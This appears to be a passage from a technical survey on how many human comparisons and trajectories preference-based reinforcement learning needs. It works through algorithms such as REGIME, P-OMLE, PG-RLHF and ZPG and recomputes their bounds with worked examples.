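The ratio of comparisons to trajectories is SA/(α²H), so it rises with the number of states and actions and falls as the horizon grows. Accepting a less accurate policy does not change the ratio, because both numbers grow with 1/ε². With a horizon of 1,000 steps, it would be about one comparison per trajectory.

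The paper's condition on α covers reward differences from −H to H, even for single-step comparisons. Applied as stated with H = 10, it makes 1/α² about 485 million and the number of comparisons about 78 trillion. But single-step rewards cannot differ that much. If step 3 of the interface uses only differences between −1 and 1, the proof needs α to bound the slope only over that range.

Even 4 million is far more than this small problem requires. Wang and colleagues do not make the following calculation, but it uses only quantities and steps from their proof. There are 40 state-action pairs, and the learner has to know the reward of each to within about ε/H = 0.1. About 1/(α² × 0.1²), or 2,600, comparisons with the reference are enough for each pair, which makes about 100,000 comparisons in total. The learner can request them when it first visits each pair, so it still needs only 40,000 trajectories.

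The difference is a factor of d, which is 40 here. The general proof requires each label to be √d times more accurate, so that the combined errors of d labels cannot exclude the true reward function from the plausible set. In a table, the reward of one pair gives no information about the others, so the errors don't need to be combined this way. Most of the 4 million comparisons are therefore needed only because the theorem covers many reward classes at once.

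Both counts rely on bounds that assume every comparison is as noisy as a fair coin toss. The previous section's calculation for single options used the actual noise and gave about 500 comparisons for a standard error of 0.1 at a reward difference of 1. At that rate, 40 pairs need about 20,000 comparisons, although a standard error for each pair is weaker than a guarantee that covers all pairs at once.

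All these figures also assume that repeated answers to the same question are independent. Under Theorem 4, people would judge each of the 40 pairs against the reference about 100,000 times, but a person who sees the same two items again will probably repeat the earlier answer. Wang and colleagues raise this doubt when they extend the method to rankings of several items. Asking many different people would help, but the preference curve would then have to describe how people differ as well as how one person's answers vary.

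### Using each comparison directly

Wang and colleagues suspect that the interface needs so many comparisons because it treats the underlying algorithm as a black box. They test this on OMLE, an algorithm that can handle whole-trajectory rewards. OMLE keeps a set of plausible models of the environment, picks the policy with the highest value in any of them, runs it, and drops the models that fit the new data poorly. With the interface, OMLE tolerates errors of about ε/√d, so Theorem 4 gives about d³/(α²ε²) comparisons.

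Their modified version, P-OMLE, has no interface. In each round it does the following:

1. Choose the policy, reward function and transition model that together promise the largest gain over the reference trajectory τ₀.
2. Run the policy and ask people for a single comparison between the new trajectory and τ₀.
3. Run any further policies needed to learn the transitions.
4. Keep only the reward functions and transition models under which the data so far are nearly as probable as under the best-fitting ones.

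Let N be the number of trajectories needed to learn the transitions, and |𝓡| the number of candidate reward functions. P-OMLE then needs about

N + H²·d·ln|𝓡|/(α²ε²)

trajectories, and at most as many comparisons. The dependence on d falls from cubic to linear.

In practice the gain is smaller, because ln|𝓡| usually grows with d as well. If a reward function consists of d weights, each stored to a fixed number of digits, ln|𝓡| is proportional to d. Leaving aside the term N, the number of comparisons then grows as d³ for the interface and as H²d² for P-OMLE. With H = 10, P-OMLE needs fewer comparisons only if d is above roughly 100, and at d = 1,000 it needs about a tenth as many.

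P-OMLE also lacks two advantages of the interface. It requests a comparison in every round, even when the answer is no longer in doubt, so hard-to-learn transitions lead to more comparisons. The number of trajectories it needs also depends on α. Wang and colleagues call the sample complexity "basically the same", which is true only if α is not too small. For whole trajectories of ten steps, 1/α² can reach 485 million, which would make the second term much larger than the first. The interface avoids this because people can judge the same trajectory many times without the environment being run again. It therefore suits problems in which trajectories are expensive to collect, such as those with real robots.

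### Better choices of what to compare

A random policy usually does badly, so τ₀ is probably a poor trajectory. As the learner improves, the gap between its trajectories and τ₀ widens, and the comparisons move towards the flat end of the preference curve. Wu and Sun (2023), in *Making RL with Preference-Based Feedback Efficient via Randomization*, instead compare a trajectory from the latest policy with one from the policy before it. Their algorithm draws pairs of reward functions at random from a distribution that fits the earlier answers. It requests a comparison only if the two functions in a pair typically disagree by more than a set threshold about the difference in reward between the trajectories.

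Their guarantee covers the regret during learning, while Theorem 4 concerns only the final policy. However, for problems whose transitions and rewards are linear in d features, their bound on the number of comparisons contains d⁴ and still grows with 1/α².

Wu and Sun also cite a lower bound that Sekhari and colleagues proved for dueling bandits in which the best option depends on the situation. If an algorithm's regret over T rounds is at most of order T^(1−β), then on some problem it must make at least on the order of T^(2β) comparisons. Its average regret per round is ε = T^(−β), so it needs at least on the order of 1/ε² comparisons. For algorithms that keep regret low, choosing comparisons more cleverly can reduce the factors involving d, H and α, but not the dependence on ε.

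Wang and colleagues conjectured that the worst-case slope α could give way to a local one. Ben Yahmed, Abeille and Calauzènes (2026), in *On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits*, prove a result of this kind for single decisions. As their learner improves, it increasingly compares good options with each other. Their rewards are nearly equal, and the curve there has its maximum slope of 1/4. For rewards that are linear in d features, the regret is about

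d√T + d³/α.

The first term is the usual rate for observed rewards, and α appears only in the second, which does not grow with T. Ben Yahmed and colleagues conclude that comparisons are as statistically efficient as rewards, but the bound supports this only for very long runs. If rewards range from −5 to 5 and d = 10, the second term is about 22 million, and the first term overtakes it only after some 5 trillion rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms. Their algorithm did better than most earlier methods in simulations of just 2,000 rounds, so the second term may well overstate how much is lost by using comparisons.

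For problems with many steps, Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025), in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, also build on ordinary reward-based algorithms. They collect trajectory pairs in batches and use experimental design to pick the most informative ones for people to judge. In their experiments, this method performed competitively with learning from rewards and needed only a small number of comparisons.

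### Unknown and flat preference curves

The interface requires a known preference curve with a minimum slope. Without either condition, the best policy can remain undetermined, as noted in the first section. Wang and colleagues prove this for both conditions using a choice between a certain outcome and a gamble.

In the paper's example of an unknown curve, people prefer outcome x to y 70 per cent of the time, y to z 80 per cent, and x to z 90.3 per cent. The learner knows these probabilities exactly but doesn't know whether they came from the logistic curve or from one made of straight lines, with a slope of 1 for reward differences up to 0.3 and about 0.5 beyond that.

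| | Reward of x | Reward of y | Reward of z | Average of a gamble with a 61% chance of x and a 39% chance of z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic curve | 0.847 | 0 | −1.386 | −0.024 |
| Straight-line curve | 0.2 | 0 | −0.3 | +0.005 |

Both sets of rewards fit the answers equally well. Under the first, the learner should take y for certain, and under the second it should take the gamble. (The paper prints the two chances the wrong way round, which would make y the better choice under both curves.)

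The example proves the point, but the possible loss is small. The two curves lead to different decisions only if the chance of x lies between 60 and 62 per cent, and the wrong choice then loses at most about two per cent of the reward range. Whether not knowing the curve does serious harm depends on how much the candidate curves differ.

A flat curve can cause much larger errors. In the earlier case of people who always choose the better item, their choices fit rewards of 0.5, 0 and −1 for x, y and z as well as they fit 1, 0 and −0.5. The even gamble on x or z is worth 0.25 less than y under the first set of rewards and 0.25 more under the second, a difference from y of a sixth of the reward range in each case.

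Neither problem arises if the environment is deterministic and starts from a known state, because each sequence of actions is then like a single option with a fixed utility, and knowing how the options rank is enough. Single-turn text generation fits this description if each prompt is treated as a separate problem. For environments that involve chance, later theory often still assumes that the curve is known. *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (2026), for example, makes this assumption even though it allows for several imperfect sources of preferences.

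### Preferences that no reward explains

A reward function puts all trajectories in a single order, so it cannot reproduce cyclic preferences. Psychologists have found such cycles in individual people. Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues note in *Contextual Dueling Bandits* (2015) that cycles can also arise in a group whose members each have a consistent order. For example, one third of users might rank three options A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B. Two thirds of them would then prefer A to B, two thirds B to C, and two thirds C to A.

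Dudík and colleagues propose a definition of "best" that works even here. Their von Neumann winner is a way of choosing at random that wins at least half of its comparisons against any single option. In the example of the three groups, it picks each option a third of the time. Such a winner always exists, because the comparison is a game in which two players each choose an option and the preferred option wins. The game treats both players alike, so von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees each a strategy that does not lose on average.

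When preferences are less regular, the von Neumann winner can favour an option other than the Borda winner. Suppose A beats B 90 per cent of the time, B beats C 70 per cent of the time, and C beats A 60 per cent of the time. The von Neumann winner puts probability 2/7 on A, 1/7 on B and 4/7 on C. A is the Borda winner, with an average of 65 per cent against the other two, but any policy that relied heavily on A would lose to C.

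Another weakness of the Borda winner is that adding copies of an existing option can change it. This matters in reinforcement learning because a large class of policies may contain many that behave identically. Copies do not affect the von Neumann winner's performance. If a Condorcet winner exists, it is the only von Neumann winner.

Wang and colleagues extend the definition from single options to policies. They set up a game in which two players each control their own copy of the environment, and neither sees what happens in the other's. At the end, people compare the two trajectories, and the player with the preferred one wins. An equilibrium strategy of this game is a von Neumann winner for the original problem.

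If people judge only the final state, such as how clean a kitchen is, existing algorithms can solve the game. Each player runs an algorithm for environments whose rewards an adversary may change from one round to the next, and receives 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. This is the many-step version of Sparring. In the tabular case it takes about

S²AH³/ε² rounds,

each with two trajectories and one comparison. With S = 10, A = 4, H = 10 and ε = 0.1, that makes 40 million rounds, after which no other policy beats the result more than 55 per cent of the time. For environments with linear structure in d features, the corresponding bound is d⁷H¹⁴/ε⁷, which is far too large to be of practical use. If people judge whole trajectories, a variant of OMLE works in principle, with a cost that depends on how complex the class of possible preferences is.

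The formula does not contain α because the learner does not convert preferences into rewards, so a flat curve causes no difficulty. One comparison per round is more than the final-state problem needs. Ten final states form only 45 pairs, and estimating each preference to within 0.1 takes on the order of 100 comparisons. The learner could collect these roughly 4,500 answers as the pairs first come up, then simulate all later comparisons from its estimates. This calculation is not in the paper, and it drops constants as the others do. It suggests that for small problems with circular preferences, most of the data the learner needs is trajectories.

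It is harder to say how much of this bound is overhead, because without a reward function there is no known-reward benchmark. The bound is larger by a factor of S than the H³SA/ε² trajectories of the standard tabular problem, but the two problems have different goals, and ε now measures a chance of winning instead of a return. The extra factor may also come from the method, since an algorithm that is safe against any adversary solves a harder problem than this one. Exploring well enough to prepare for every possible reward requires on the order of S²AH³/ε² trajectories, a lower bound that *Near-Minimax Sample Complexity for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning under Generative Models* (2026) attributes to Ridel and Cohen, but that task is also harder than finding a single von Neumann winner.

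A learner that knows from the start how likely people are to prefer any trajectory to any other would be a closer counterpart to a learner with a known reward. It would need no human judgements, and for single-turn text, where the transitions are also known, it would need no trajectories either. Every comparison would then count as overhead, as it does when the baseline is a learner that knows the rewards.

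If a reward function exists and the environment is deterministic, the von Neumann winner is the best policy, so a direct comparison with reward-based learning is possible. When outcomes are random, the von Neumann winner can differ from the best policy. In the earlier example of a steady option A and a risky option B, a learner that maximises reward should choose B, but A wins most of the comparisons, so it is the von Neumann winner.

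## Collecting all behaviour first and asking people afterwards

With the Preference-to-Reward interface, training may pause up to d times for human answers. The learner can avoid these pauses by running all its trajectories first and having people judge them in a single session. But it then has to explore before it has any information about what people want, so its trajectories must be useful whatever people answer.

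### Exploring without a reward

Jin and colleagues studied a version of this problem that they call reward-free exploration. In the first phase, the learner runs trajectories but receives no rewards. In the second, it receives a reward function, possibly one that an adversary chose, and must find an ε-optimal policy from the recorded trajectories alone. Their algorithm works as follows:

1. For each state s and step h, invent a reward of 1 for being in s at step h and 0 for everything else. Run an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm on this reward to get policies that reach s at step h as often as possible.
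2. Change these policies so that they pick a random action once they arrive.
3. Run policies drawn at random from the whole collection and record every transition.
4. Estimate the transition probabilities by counting. When a reward function arrives, plan in the estimated model.

Some states are so hard to reach that the learner can never collect enough data about them, but it can safely ignore them. Suppose no policy reaches a given state at a given step with probability above ε/(2SH²). There are at most SH such pairs of state and step, and reaching one changes the total reward by at most H, so together they change the value of any policy by at most SH × H × ε/(2SH²) = ε/2.

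For small ε, the algorithm needs about H⁵S²A/ε² trajectories. Jin and colleagues also prove that every reward-free method needs at least order H²S²A/ε², even if the transitions are the same at every step. With those transitions and a reward fixed in advance, H²SA/ε² is enough. For transitions that can change from step to step, *Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration* (Ridel and Cohen, 2026) raised the lower bound to H³S²A/ε², which an algorithm from 2021 already matched. In both cases, preparing for every possible reward multiplies the number of trajectories needed by S. In the first section's example with 20 states, the number rises from ten million to 200 million.

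If ε is not small, Jin and colleagues' algorithm can need far more data, because its bound has a second term of S⁴AH⁷/ε. With S = 100, H = 10 and ε = 1, that term is a million times larger than the first. Ridel and Cohen reduce the second term to H⁴S²A/ε. In the same example, this is ten times the leading term of their bound.

### Where the extra factor S comes from

If the reward is fixed, the learner needs only one number for each state and action, the average value of the next state. A learner that must be ready for any reward needs the whole distribution over next states.

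Suppose an action leads to one of 100 states with equal probability, and the learner has tried it 10,000 times. If the reward is 1 in 50 states that were fixed in advance and 0 in the others, the learner's estimate of the average reward is typically off by about 0.005. Now suppose the reward is set after the data is collected and happens to be 1 in the states that came up more often than expected. Each state's frequency is off by only about 0.001, but the errors in the rewarded states are all positive, so they add up and the estimate is about 0.04 too high. Reducing that error to 0.005 would take 64 times as many tries. In general, with S states, the error after n tries is about √(S/n) instead of 1/√n, so n has to grow in proportion to S to keep the same accuracy.

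The lower bound of Jin and colleagues uses the same effect. In their construction, every action in a certain state leads to one of many final states with nearly equal probabilities, and the reward depends on the final state. A learner that can name a near-best action for exponentially many reward functions must know almost the entire distribution for each action, which takes on the order of SA/ε² trajectories. A branching tree then leads to about S copies of this state. The reward function is chosen later and can make any copy the best one to reach, so the learner has to study them all, which takes on the order of S²A/ε² trajectories. The final states keep giving reward until the end of the run, which multiplies this number by H².

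The proof needs exponentially many reward functions, whereas RLHF has only one, hidden during exploration. Zhang, Ma and Singla (2020), in *Task-agnostic Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, showed that if the data only have to work for N reward functions, log(N)·H⁵SA/ε² trajectories are enough, even if the learner sees no rewards until it has finished exploring. When N is at most polynomial in S, A and H, an algorithm by Li, Yan, Chen and Fan reaches H³SA/ε², the rate for a known reward, but only for very small ε. Ridel and Cohen match this leading term and shrink the remaining one, so the rate also holds for larger ε. Hiding the reward during exploration therefore adds little to the data needed, and the extra factor of S comes from preparing for every possible reward. That factor also depends on the tabular setting. *Reward-Free RL is No Harder Than Reward-Aware RL* (2022) finds no such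 increase in linear MDPs, where d known features determine the transitions.

### How REGIME chooses what people compare

After reward-free exploration the learner knows how its environment behaves, but it still needs to find out what people want. Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Reward-Agnostic Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, add this part with an algorithm called REGIME. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of d known features, such as a robot's speed or its distance from the nearest wall, and that people compare whole trajectories according to the Bradley–Terry model. If φ(π) stands for the average features that policy π collects over a run, its value is w·φ(π), and the weights w are all that people have to supply. (The weights may differ from step to step, which adds powers of H that the following rates leave out.)

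REGIME goes through these steps:

1. Explore without rewards and estimate the transitions.
2. In the estimated model, find the two policies whose average features differ most in directions that earlier pairs have not covered.
3. Add this pair to the list and repeat step 2 until there are N pairs.
4. Run both policies of each pair once in the real environment.
5. Ask people to compare the two trajectories in each of the N pairs.
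6. Fit the weights by maximum likelihood.
7. Choose the policy with the highest value under the estimated weights and transitions.

REGIME measures coverage with a matrix Σ, which starts as λ times the identity matrix. Each chosen pair adds xxᵀ to Σ, where x is the difference between the pair's features. REGIME scores each new pair by xᵀΣ⁻¹x and chooses the one with the highest score. Suppose there are two features, λ is 1, and nine earlier pairs each differed by 1 in the first feature only. Another pair like these would score 1/10, while a pair that differs by 1 in only the second feature would score 1. A pair that differs only in the first feature would have to differ by more than about 3.2 to be chosen instead.

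The proof shows why this choice works. Let ŵ be the estimated weights and π̂ the policy REGIME returns. If the transitions are known, π̂ falls short of the best policy π\* by at most

(φ(π\*) − φ(π̂)) · (w − ŵ),

because π̂ is at least as good as π\* under the estimated weights. This product is small if the data cover the direction in which π\* and π̂ differ and the weights are accurate in the directions that the data cover. REGIME always chose the least covered pair, so the difference between π\* and π̂ cannot be covered worse than the average chosen pair was at the time, which puts its coverage error at about √(d/N). The error in the weights is about √d/α. The shortfall is therefore at most about d/(α√N), and it drops to ε once

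N = d²/(α²ε²).

This number contains neither S nor A, because people only have to determine the weights. They never have to judge a trajectory of π\* or π̂.

The learner has only estimated transitions, and these distort the average features. If the estimated transition probabilities are off by ε′, the policy loses about √d·ε′, so the model has to be accurate to within ε/√d. The number of exploration trajectories grows with the inverse square of the required accuracy, so it rises from S²A/ε² to S²Ad/ε².

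### Labels per pair: the comparison with asking every round

In *Dueling RL*, Pacchiano, Saha and Lee (2021) had solved a similar problem by asking people in every round. Their algorithm fits the weights to the answers so far and discards any policy that is clearly worse than another. It then picks the two remaining policies whose features differ most in directions the data has not yet covered. It runs each policy once, asks a person to compare the two runs, and updates its estimates of the weights and transitions.

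Leaving out H, their bound on the regret over T rounds is about d√T/α + S√(AdT). Dividing by T gives the average shortfall per round, which falls to ε after about

(S²Ad + d²/α²)/ε² rounds.

The first term comes from learning the transitions and the second from learning the weights. As Zhan and colleagues point out, REGIME needs as many trajectory pairs as Pacchiano and colleagues' algorithm. But that algorithm requests a label in every round, including the many rounds it needs only to learn the transitions, while REGIME requests labels only to learn the weights.

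How much this saves depends on the reward range R. With S = 100, A = 5, d = 10 and ε = 1, learning the transitions takes S²Ad = 500,000 pairs, ignoring constants.

| Reward range R | 1/α | Trajectory pairs, both methods | Labels, Pacchiano and colleagues | Labels, REGIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.1 | 503,000 | 503,000 | 2,600 |
| 3 | 22 | 549,000 | 549,000 | 49,000 |
| 5 | 150 | 2.8 million | 2.8 million | 2.3 million |

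At R = 1, REGIME needs about 200 times fewer labels. If a label takes ten seconds, that is seven hours of human work instead of 1,400. At R = 5 it saves less than a fifth, because nearly all the pairs are used to learn the weights. The two terms are equal when R is about 4.2.

The table uses 1/α = 2 + exp(R) + exp(−R), as in the first section. Zhan and colleagues write exp(2R) and exp(−2R) in their definition, although they later describe the growth as exp(R). With exp(2R), the 2.3 million labels in the last row would become 49 billion.

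The first row also understates how much data both methods need. If no two trajectories differ by more than 1 in reward, every policy is within 1 of the best, so any policy satisfies ε = 1. An error of a fifth of the range, as in the last row, requires ε = 0.2. That takes 12.5 million pairs for the transitions and 65,000 labels for REGIME, with the same ratio between them. The omitted factors also matter, since even if all features and weights have length at most 1, the full bound on the number of labels contains H⁵, which is 100,000 for ten steps. The figures are therefore useful for comparing the two methods, but they would be a poor basis for deciding how much data to collect.

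### What the single session is worth

Label counts can understate the practical gain, because people can work on all the comparisons in parallel and engineers can tune the rest of the system without their help. Zhan and colleagues liken this approach to InstructGPT, an early language model that OpenAI trained with RLHF, for which people gave most of their judgements independently of the later training.

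The same trajectories can also be reused for more than one reward. Chen and colleagues list this reuse as an advantage of learning a model of the environment. Suppose ten groups of users want different behaviour from the same robot. REGIME can show all ten groups the same pairs, so with R = 1 and ε = 1 it still needs about 503,000 pairs, plus 26,000 labels in total. Ten separate runs of the method of Pacchiano and colleagues would need five million pairs and five million labels. Reusing the pairs works only if every group's reward is a weighted sum of the same features.

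For a single reward, the exploration takes a lot of data. If we ignore factors of H, a learner with a known reward needs SA/ε² = 500 trajectories in the example, a thousand times fewer than REGIME uses to learn the transitions. The Preference-to-Reward interface avoids this separate exploration. A simulator may generate half a million pairs in very little time, but a real robot that takes ten seconds per run would need almost four months.

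Fewer trajectories may be enough. If each of the d weights has a fixed number of digits, the logarithm of the number of possible reward functions is proportional to d, and the result of Zhang, Ma and Singla then suggests that about dSA/ε², or 5,000, trajectories are needed. However, their learner eventually receives numerical rewards for the recorded steps. Their exploration guarantee is also too weak for REGIME, which must be able to predict the features of every policy, including bad ones, to choose its pairs.

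REGIME also runs bad policies in the real environment, because it cannot identify the ones people would dislike. Pacchiano and colleagues' algorithm gradually stops running such policies, and its regret bound limits the total harm during learning. It also allows rewards that depend on the whole trajectory, while REGIME needs rewards that add up over the steps.

Both methods must find the pair of policies with the largest uncovered difference, which Schlaginhaufen and colleagues point out is intractable even in tabular problems. They instead draw random weights, which vary more in directions the data have not covered, and use an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm to find a good policy for those weights. This takes about d³/(αε²) rounds with one comparison each. In the example, that is 5,100 comparisons at R = 1, twice as many as REGIME, but only 150,000 at R = 5, where REGIME needs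 2.3 million. The random weights depend on earlier trajectories but not on people's answers, so this method could also leave all the questions until the end. Each round requires a new policy, but a learner that has already explored without rewards can compute it in its estimated model, without running more trajectories to find it.

### How much depends on the features

REGIME needs few labels because the reward has few unknown weights. If nobody knows suitable features, every state-action pair needs its own weight, and d rises from 10 to 500. At R = 1 and ε = 1, REGIME then needs 25 million pairs for the transitions and 6.5 million labels, and its saving over Pacchiano and colleagues shrinks from a factor of 200 to about five. If the chosen features leave out something people care about, the guarantee no longer holds, and more labels of the same kind may not fix the error. Assuming known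 features also excludes neural reward models that learn their own.

Where the features determine the transitions as well, Zhan and colleagues give a version of REGIME whose data requirements do not depend on the number of states. It needs the same number of labels and about d⁶/ε² trajectory pairs, without factors of H. With d = 10 and ε = 1 that is a million pairs, twice as many as in the tabular example, so with five actions this version needs fewer pairs than the tabular one only above about 140 states.

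Choosing all the questions in advance has a further drawback when R is large. Policies with very different features often have very different rewards, and comparisons between them fall on the flat part of the preference curve. Zhan and colleagues also offer a variant in which people compare single actions, which usually keeps the differences smaller. A learner that receives answers along the way can move towards closer comparisons between good policies. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with language models in which fewer than 20,000 labels gathered during training matched the result of 200,000 gathered beforehand, although part of that gain came from other changes to the algorithm.

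## Policy gradient methods with a learned reward model and without one

Most of the many-step algorithms discussed so far choose a policy by planning in an estimated model of the environment. Engineers who train language models usually use policy gradient methods instead. These methods start from an existing policy and improve it through many small updates, each of which requires fresh information about how good the current policy is. A reward model fitted to one set of human answers can provide this information for thousands of updates. Without a reward model, people have to answer new questions at every update.

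### How policy gradient learning works

Policy gradient methods adjust the policy's parameters, such as the weights of a neural network, in a direction that raises the average return. One version, natural policy gradient, multiplies the probability of each action by exp(ηQ) and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Q is the expected total reward from taking that action and then following the current policy, and η is the step size. If two actions each have a probability of 50 per cent, their Q-values are 6 and 5, and η is 0.1, one update raises the probability of the better action to 52.5 per cent.

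Each update changes how the learner behaves later in a run, which changes Q, so the learner has to run new trajectories and estimate Q again before the next update. If it observes rewards, it adds them up along these trajectories. If it has a reward model, it adds up the model's estimates instead, and nobody needs to look at the trajectories.

Plain policy gradient methods explore badly. If the only reward comes after one particular sequence of ten actions, with four choices at each step, a random policy finds it about once in a million runs. Until then the estimated gradient is zero. Agarwal, Henaff and colleagues (2020) list a lower bound for such methods that grows exponentially with the horizon. Their algorithm, PC-PG, keeps a collection of earlier policies, starts new runs from states those policies reached, and adds a reward bonus for unfamiliar actions. In tabular and linear problems,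 it needs only a polynomial number of samples.

### PG-RLHF and its benchmark

Du, Winnicki and colleagues (2024), in *Exploration-Driven Policy Optimization in RLHF*, replaced the rewards in PC-PG with estimates fitted to comparisons and kept the rest of the algorithm nearly the same. Their version, PG-RLHF, makes the same assumptions about rewards and comparisons as REGIME, with d known features. A run ends with probability 1 − γ after each step, so it lasts about 1/(1 − γ) steps.

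The outer loop has N phases. In each phase, PG-RLHF does the following:

1. Run the latest policy K times and record the features it encounters.
2. Add the states and actions it reached to a coverage distribution, which averages the visits of all policies so far.
3. Generate M pairs of trajectories. One trajectory in each pair starts from a point that earlier policies reached and follows one of the learned policies. The other follows a fixed baseline policy from the initial state.
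4. Ask for a comparison of each pair, and fit the reward weights to the answers by maximum likelihood.
5. Pass the estimated reward to the inner loop, and add the policy it returns to the collection.

The inner loop updates the policy T times without changing the reward estimate. Before each update, it estimates Q in E small fitting steps, each using two new trajectories. Like PC-PG, it adds a bonus for actions that the coverage distribution barely includes. The next phase collects labels on the policies the inner loop has just produced.

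Du and colleagues compare the data needs of the two algorithms, leaving out constants and logarithms:

| | PG-RLHF | PC-PG |
|---|---|---|
| Steps in the environment | (NK + NTE + NM)/(1 − γ) | (NK + NTE)/(1 − γ) |
| True rewards observed | 0 | (NK + NTE)/(1 − γ) |
| Comparisons | NM | 0 |

They describe the reward function as known in PC-PG, but in the table PC-PG receives a true reward at every step. The comparison is therefore with learning from observed rewards, as in most of this theory.

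Their Theorem 4.2 bounds how far the final policy falls short of the best one. The bound is a sum of five errors, which depend on the settings as follows if the others stay fixed:

| Source of the error | How the error shrinks |
|---|---|
| Features that cannot represent Q exactly | Not at all, but it is zero in tabular and linear problems |
| Too few policy updates | 1/√T |
| Inaccurate estimates of Q | 1/E^(1/4) |
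| Inaccurate reward weights | 1/M^(1/4) |
| Incomplete exploration | 1/N |

The error in the reward weights was the hardest part to bound. The standard proof technique assumes a reward for each action, but a comparison gives information only about the difference between two sums of rewards. Du and colleagues therefore measure how unfamiliar an entire trajectory is, and show that the total over all phases grows only linearly in d, up to logarithmic factors. They have to assume that the baseline policy differs enough from the learner's policies, because the comparisons would contain no information if both always produced trajectories with the same features.

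### How far the 1/T argument holds

Since the errors from M and E shrink at the same rate, Du and colleagues treat the two numbers as about equal. The inner loop takes TE fitting steps for every M comparisons, so the ratio of comparisons to samples is about M/(TE), or 1/T. The extra trajectories for the comparisons are negligible. Du and colleagues offer this ratio as an explanation of why RLHF can work with labels on less than one per cent of the learner's experience, a share researchers have reported in practice.

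In slides for the ICML conference, Du and colleagues illustrate the argument on a problem with 22 states and 5 actions. Comparisons make up 0.962, 0.490 and 0.248 per cent of the samples when T is 50, 100 and 200. However, K, E and M were each 2,500 in every run, and the three shares match 1/(2T + 4) to every digit given. The shares therefore depend only on the settings and would be the same whether or not the algorithm learned anything.

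The number of comparisons was also the same in all three cases, at 50 × 2,500 = 125,000. The share fell only because the algorithm ran more trajectories, about 50 million at T = 200 instead of 13 million at T = 50. PC-PG needs many trajectories partly because it does not store old data to reuse after an update. With the tabular algorithm UCBVI, which needs fewer trajectories, the Preference-to-Reward interface used about 100 comparisons per trajectory. A low share of labels can therefore result from an algorithm using many trajectories, so it is a poor measure of how many labels are needed.

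Treating M and E as equal also drops some large factors. In the settings that Du and colleagues derive from the theorem, the ratio of M to E is about

d²(1 − γ)⁴/(4α²),

ignoring constants, logarithms and a factor for the baseline policy. Suppose the problem in the slides has one feature for each of its 110 state-action pairs, and γ is 0.9, as it was there. Without α, the ratio is about 0.3. But people compare whole trajectories, so for runs of ten steps 1/α² can again reach 485 million, which makes M about 150 million times as large as E. With T = 200, there would be some 730,000 comparisons for every fitting step, instead of one for every 200. The formula in the paper is even less favourable, because it allows for unusually long runs and doubles the exponent in 1/α.

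This factor is a worst case, and the true one may be far smaller. It does not depend on ε, while T must grow as 1/ε². Comparisons are therefore rare relative to inner-loop trajectories once the policy is accurate enough, but the theorem does not show that this happens at any realistic accuracy.

The absolute number of comparisons still rises steeply as the error shrinks. Because the error falls only as the fourth root of M, halving it takes 16 times as many comparisons even if nothing else changes, whereas REGIME needs only four times as many. Under the full settings for PG-RLHF, the number grows faster still, because a smaller ε also requires more exploration, which magnifies the error in the reward. Both M and N then grow as 1/ε⁶, so the total number of comparisons grows as 1/ε¹², and halving ε multiplies it by 4,096. The number of samples grows as 1/ε¹⁸, mainly because of K, which the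 1/T argument leaves out, so the share of comparisons shrinks even faster than 1/T.

Du and colleagues also analyse a version that uses neural networks for the reward, the Q-values and the policy. Its bound has an additional error term that is inversely proportional to the sixteenth root of the network's width, so halving this term takes a network 65,536 times as wide. Other terms in the bound grow with the width, and offsetting them requires more data. The analysis shows that the approach can work in principle with neural networks, but it gives no useful estimate of how many labels they need.

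### Asking people about small changes to the policy

A learner can also estimate the gradient directly from comparisons. *Zeroth-Order Policy Gradient for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback without Reward Inference* (Zhang and Ying, 2025) presents an algorithm called ZPG that does this. "Zeroth-order" means that it uses only differences in value and computes no derivatives. Direct preference optimisation, covered in the next section, also needs no separate reward model, but its derivation does not extend to environments that involve chance.

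Each update of ZPG consists of these steps:

1. Shift the d policy parameters by a small distance μ in a random direction.
2. Run the current policy and the shifted one to get pairs of trajectories.
3. Ask several people about each pair, and convert the share of wins into a reward difference through the known preference curve.
4. Average these differences, multiply by d/μ, and move the parameters by a step proportional to the result along the random direction.

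Multiplying by d/μ also magnifies errors. With ten parameters (d = 10) and a shift of μ = 0.1, an error of 0.01 in the average reward difference becomes an error of 1 in the gradient. If the shift is very small, the magnified error makes the estimate useless. If it is large, the difference no longer approximates the slope at the current policy. Zhang and Ying choose a moderate shift to balance the two errors.

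Their guarantee is that the squared length of the gradient is on average at most ε at the policy the algorithm returns. For this, ZPG needs about Hd/ε updates, H²d³/ε² pairs per update and d⁴/ε² judgements per pair, which makes

d⁸H³/ε⁵ judgements

in total, up to logarithms. With d = 10, H = 10 and ε = 1, that is ten million pairs, each judged 10,000 times, or 100 billion judgements. The rate also treats as a constant how flat the preference curve can get, although this factor grows exponentially with the reward range.

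A policy with a small gradient can still be poor. In the earlier example with one rewarded sequence of ten actions, the random policy has a gradient close to zero. A guarantee of a small gradient is therefore weaker than PG-RLHF's guarantee of a policy close to the best one in tabular and linear problems, and the two bounds cannot be compared directly.

Zhang and Ying tested ZPG on a small grid world in which chance can reverse the learner's moves. ZPG reached an average return of 1.94, against 1.80 for a reward model combined with PPO, a widely used policy gradient algorithm. Each figure has a margin of error of 0.09, so the advantage is slight. Every method received 1,000 pairs between policy updates, with 1,000 simulated judgements of each pair, or a million judgements per update. The test therefore could not show how well a reward model does with fewer labels, although needing fewer labels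 is its main attraction.

Zhang and Ying's 2026 follow-up in the Reinforcement Learning Journal, *Sign-SZPO*, drops the assumption that the preference curve is known. Its algorithm uses a majority vote to determine only which of the two policies is better, then moves the parameters towards that policy. Because it does not need the size of the difference, its bound contains the slope of the curve at zero instead of the much smaller slope at the ends.

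A majority vote over single trajectories can still favour a steady policy over a better but riskier one, so in the theory people compare batches of trajectories by their average return. To reach a gradient of length at most ε, the bound requires about d²H²/ε⁴ trajectories per batch. With d = 10, H = 10 and ε = 1, a person would have to compare 10,000 trajectories with 10,000 others for each judgement. Zhang and Ying acknowledge that people may be unable to do this accurately and that smaller batches are preferable.

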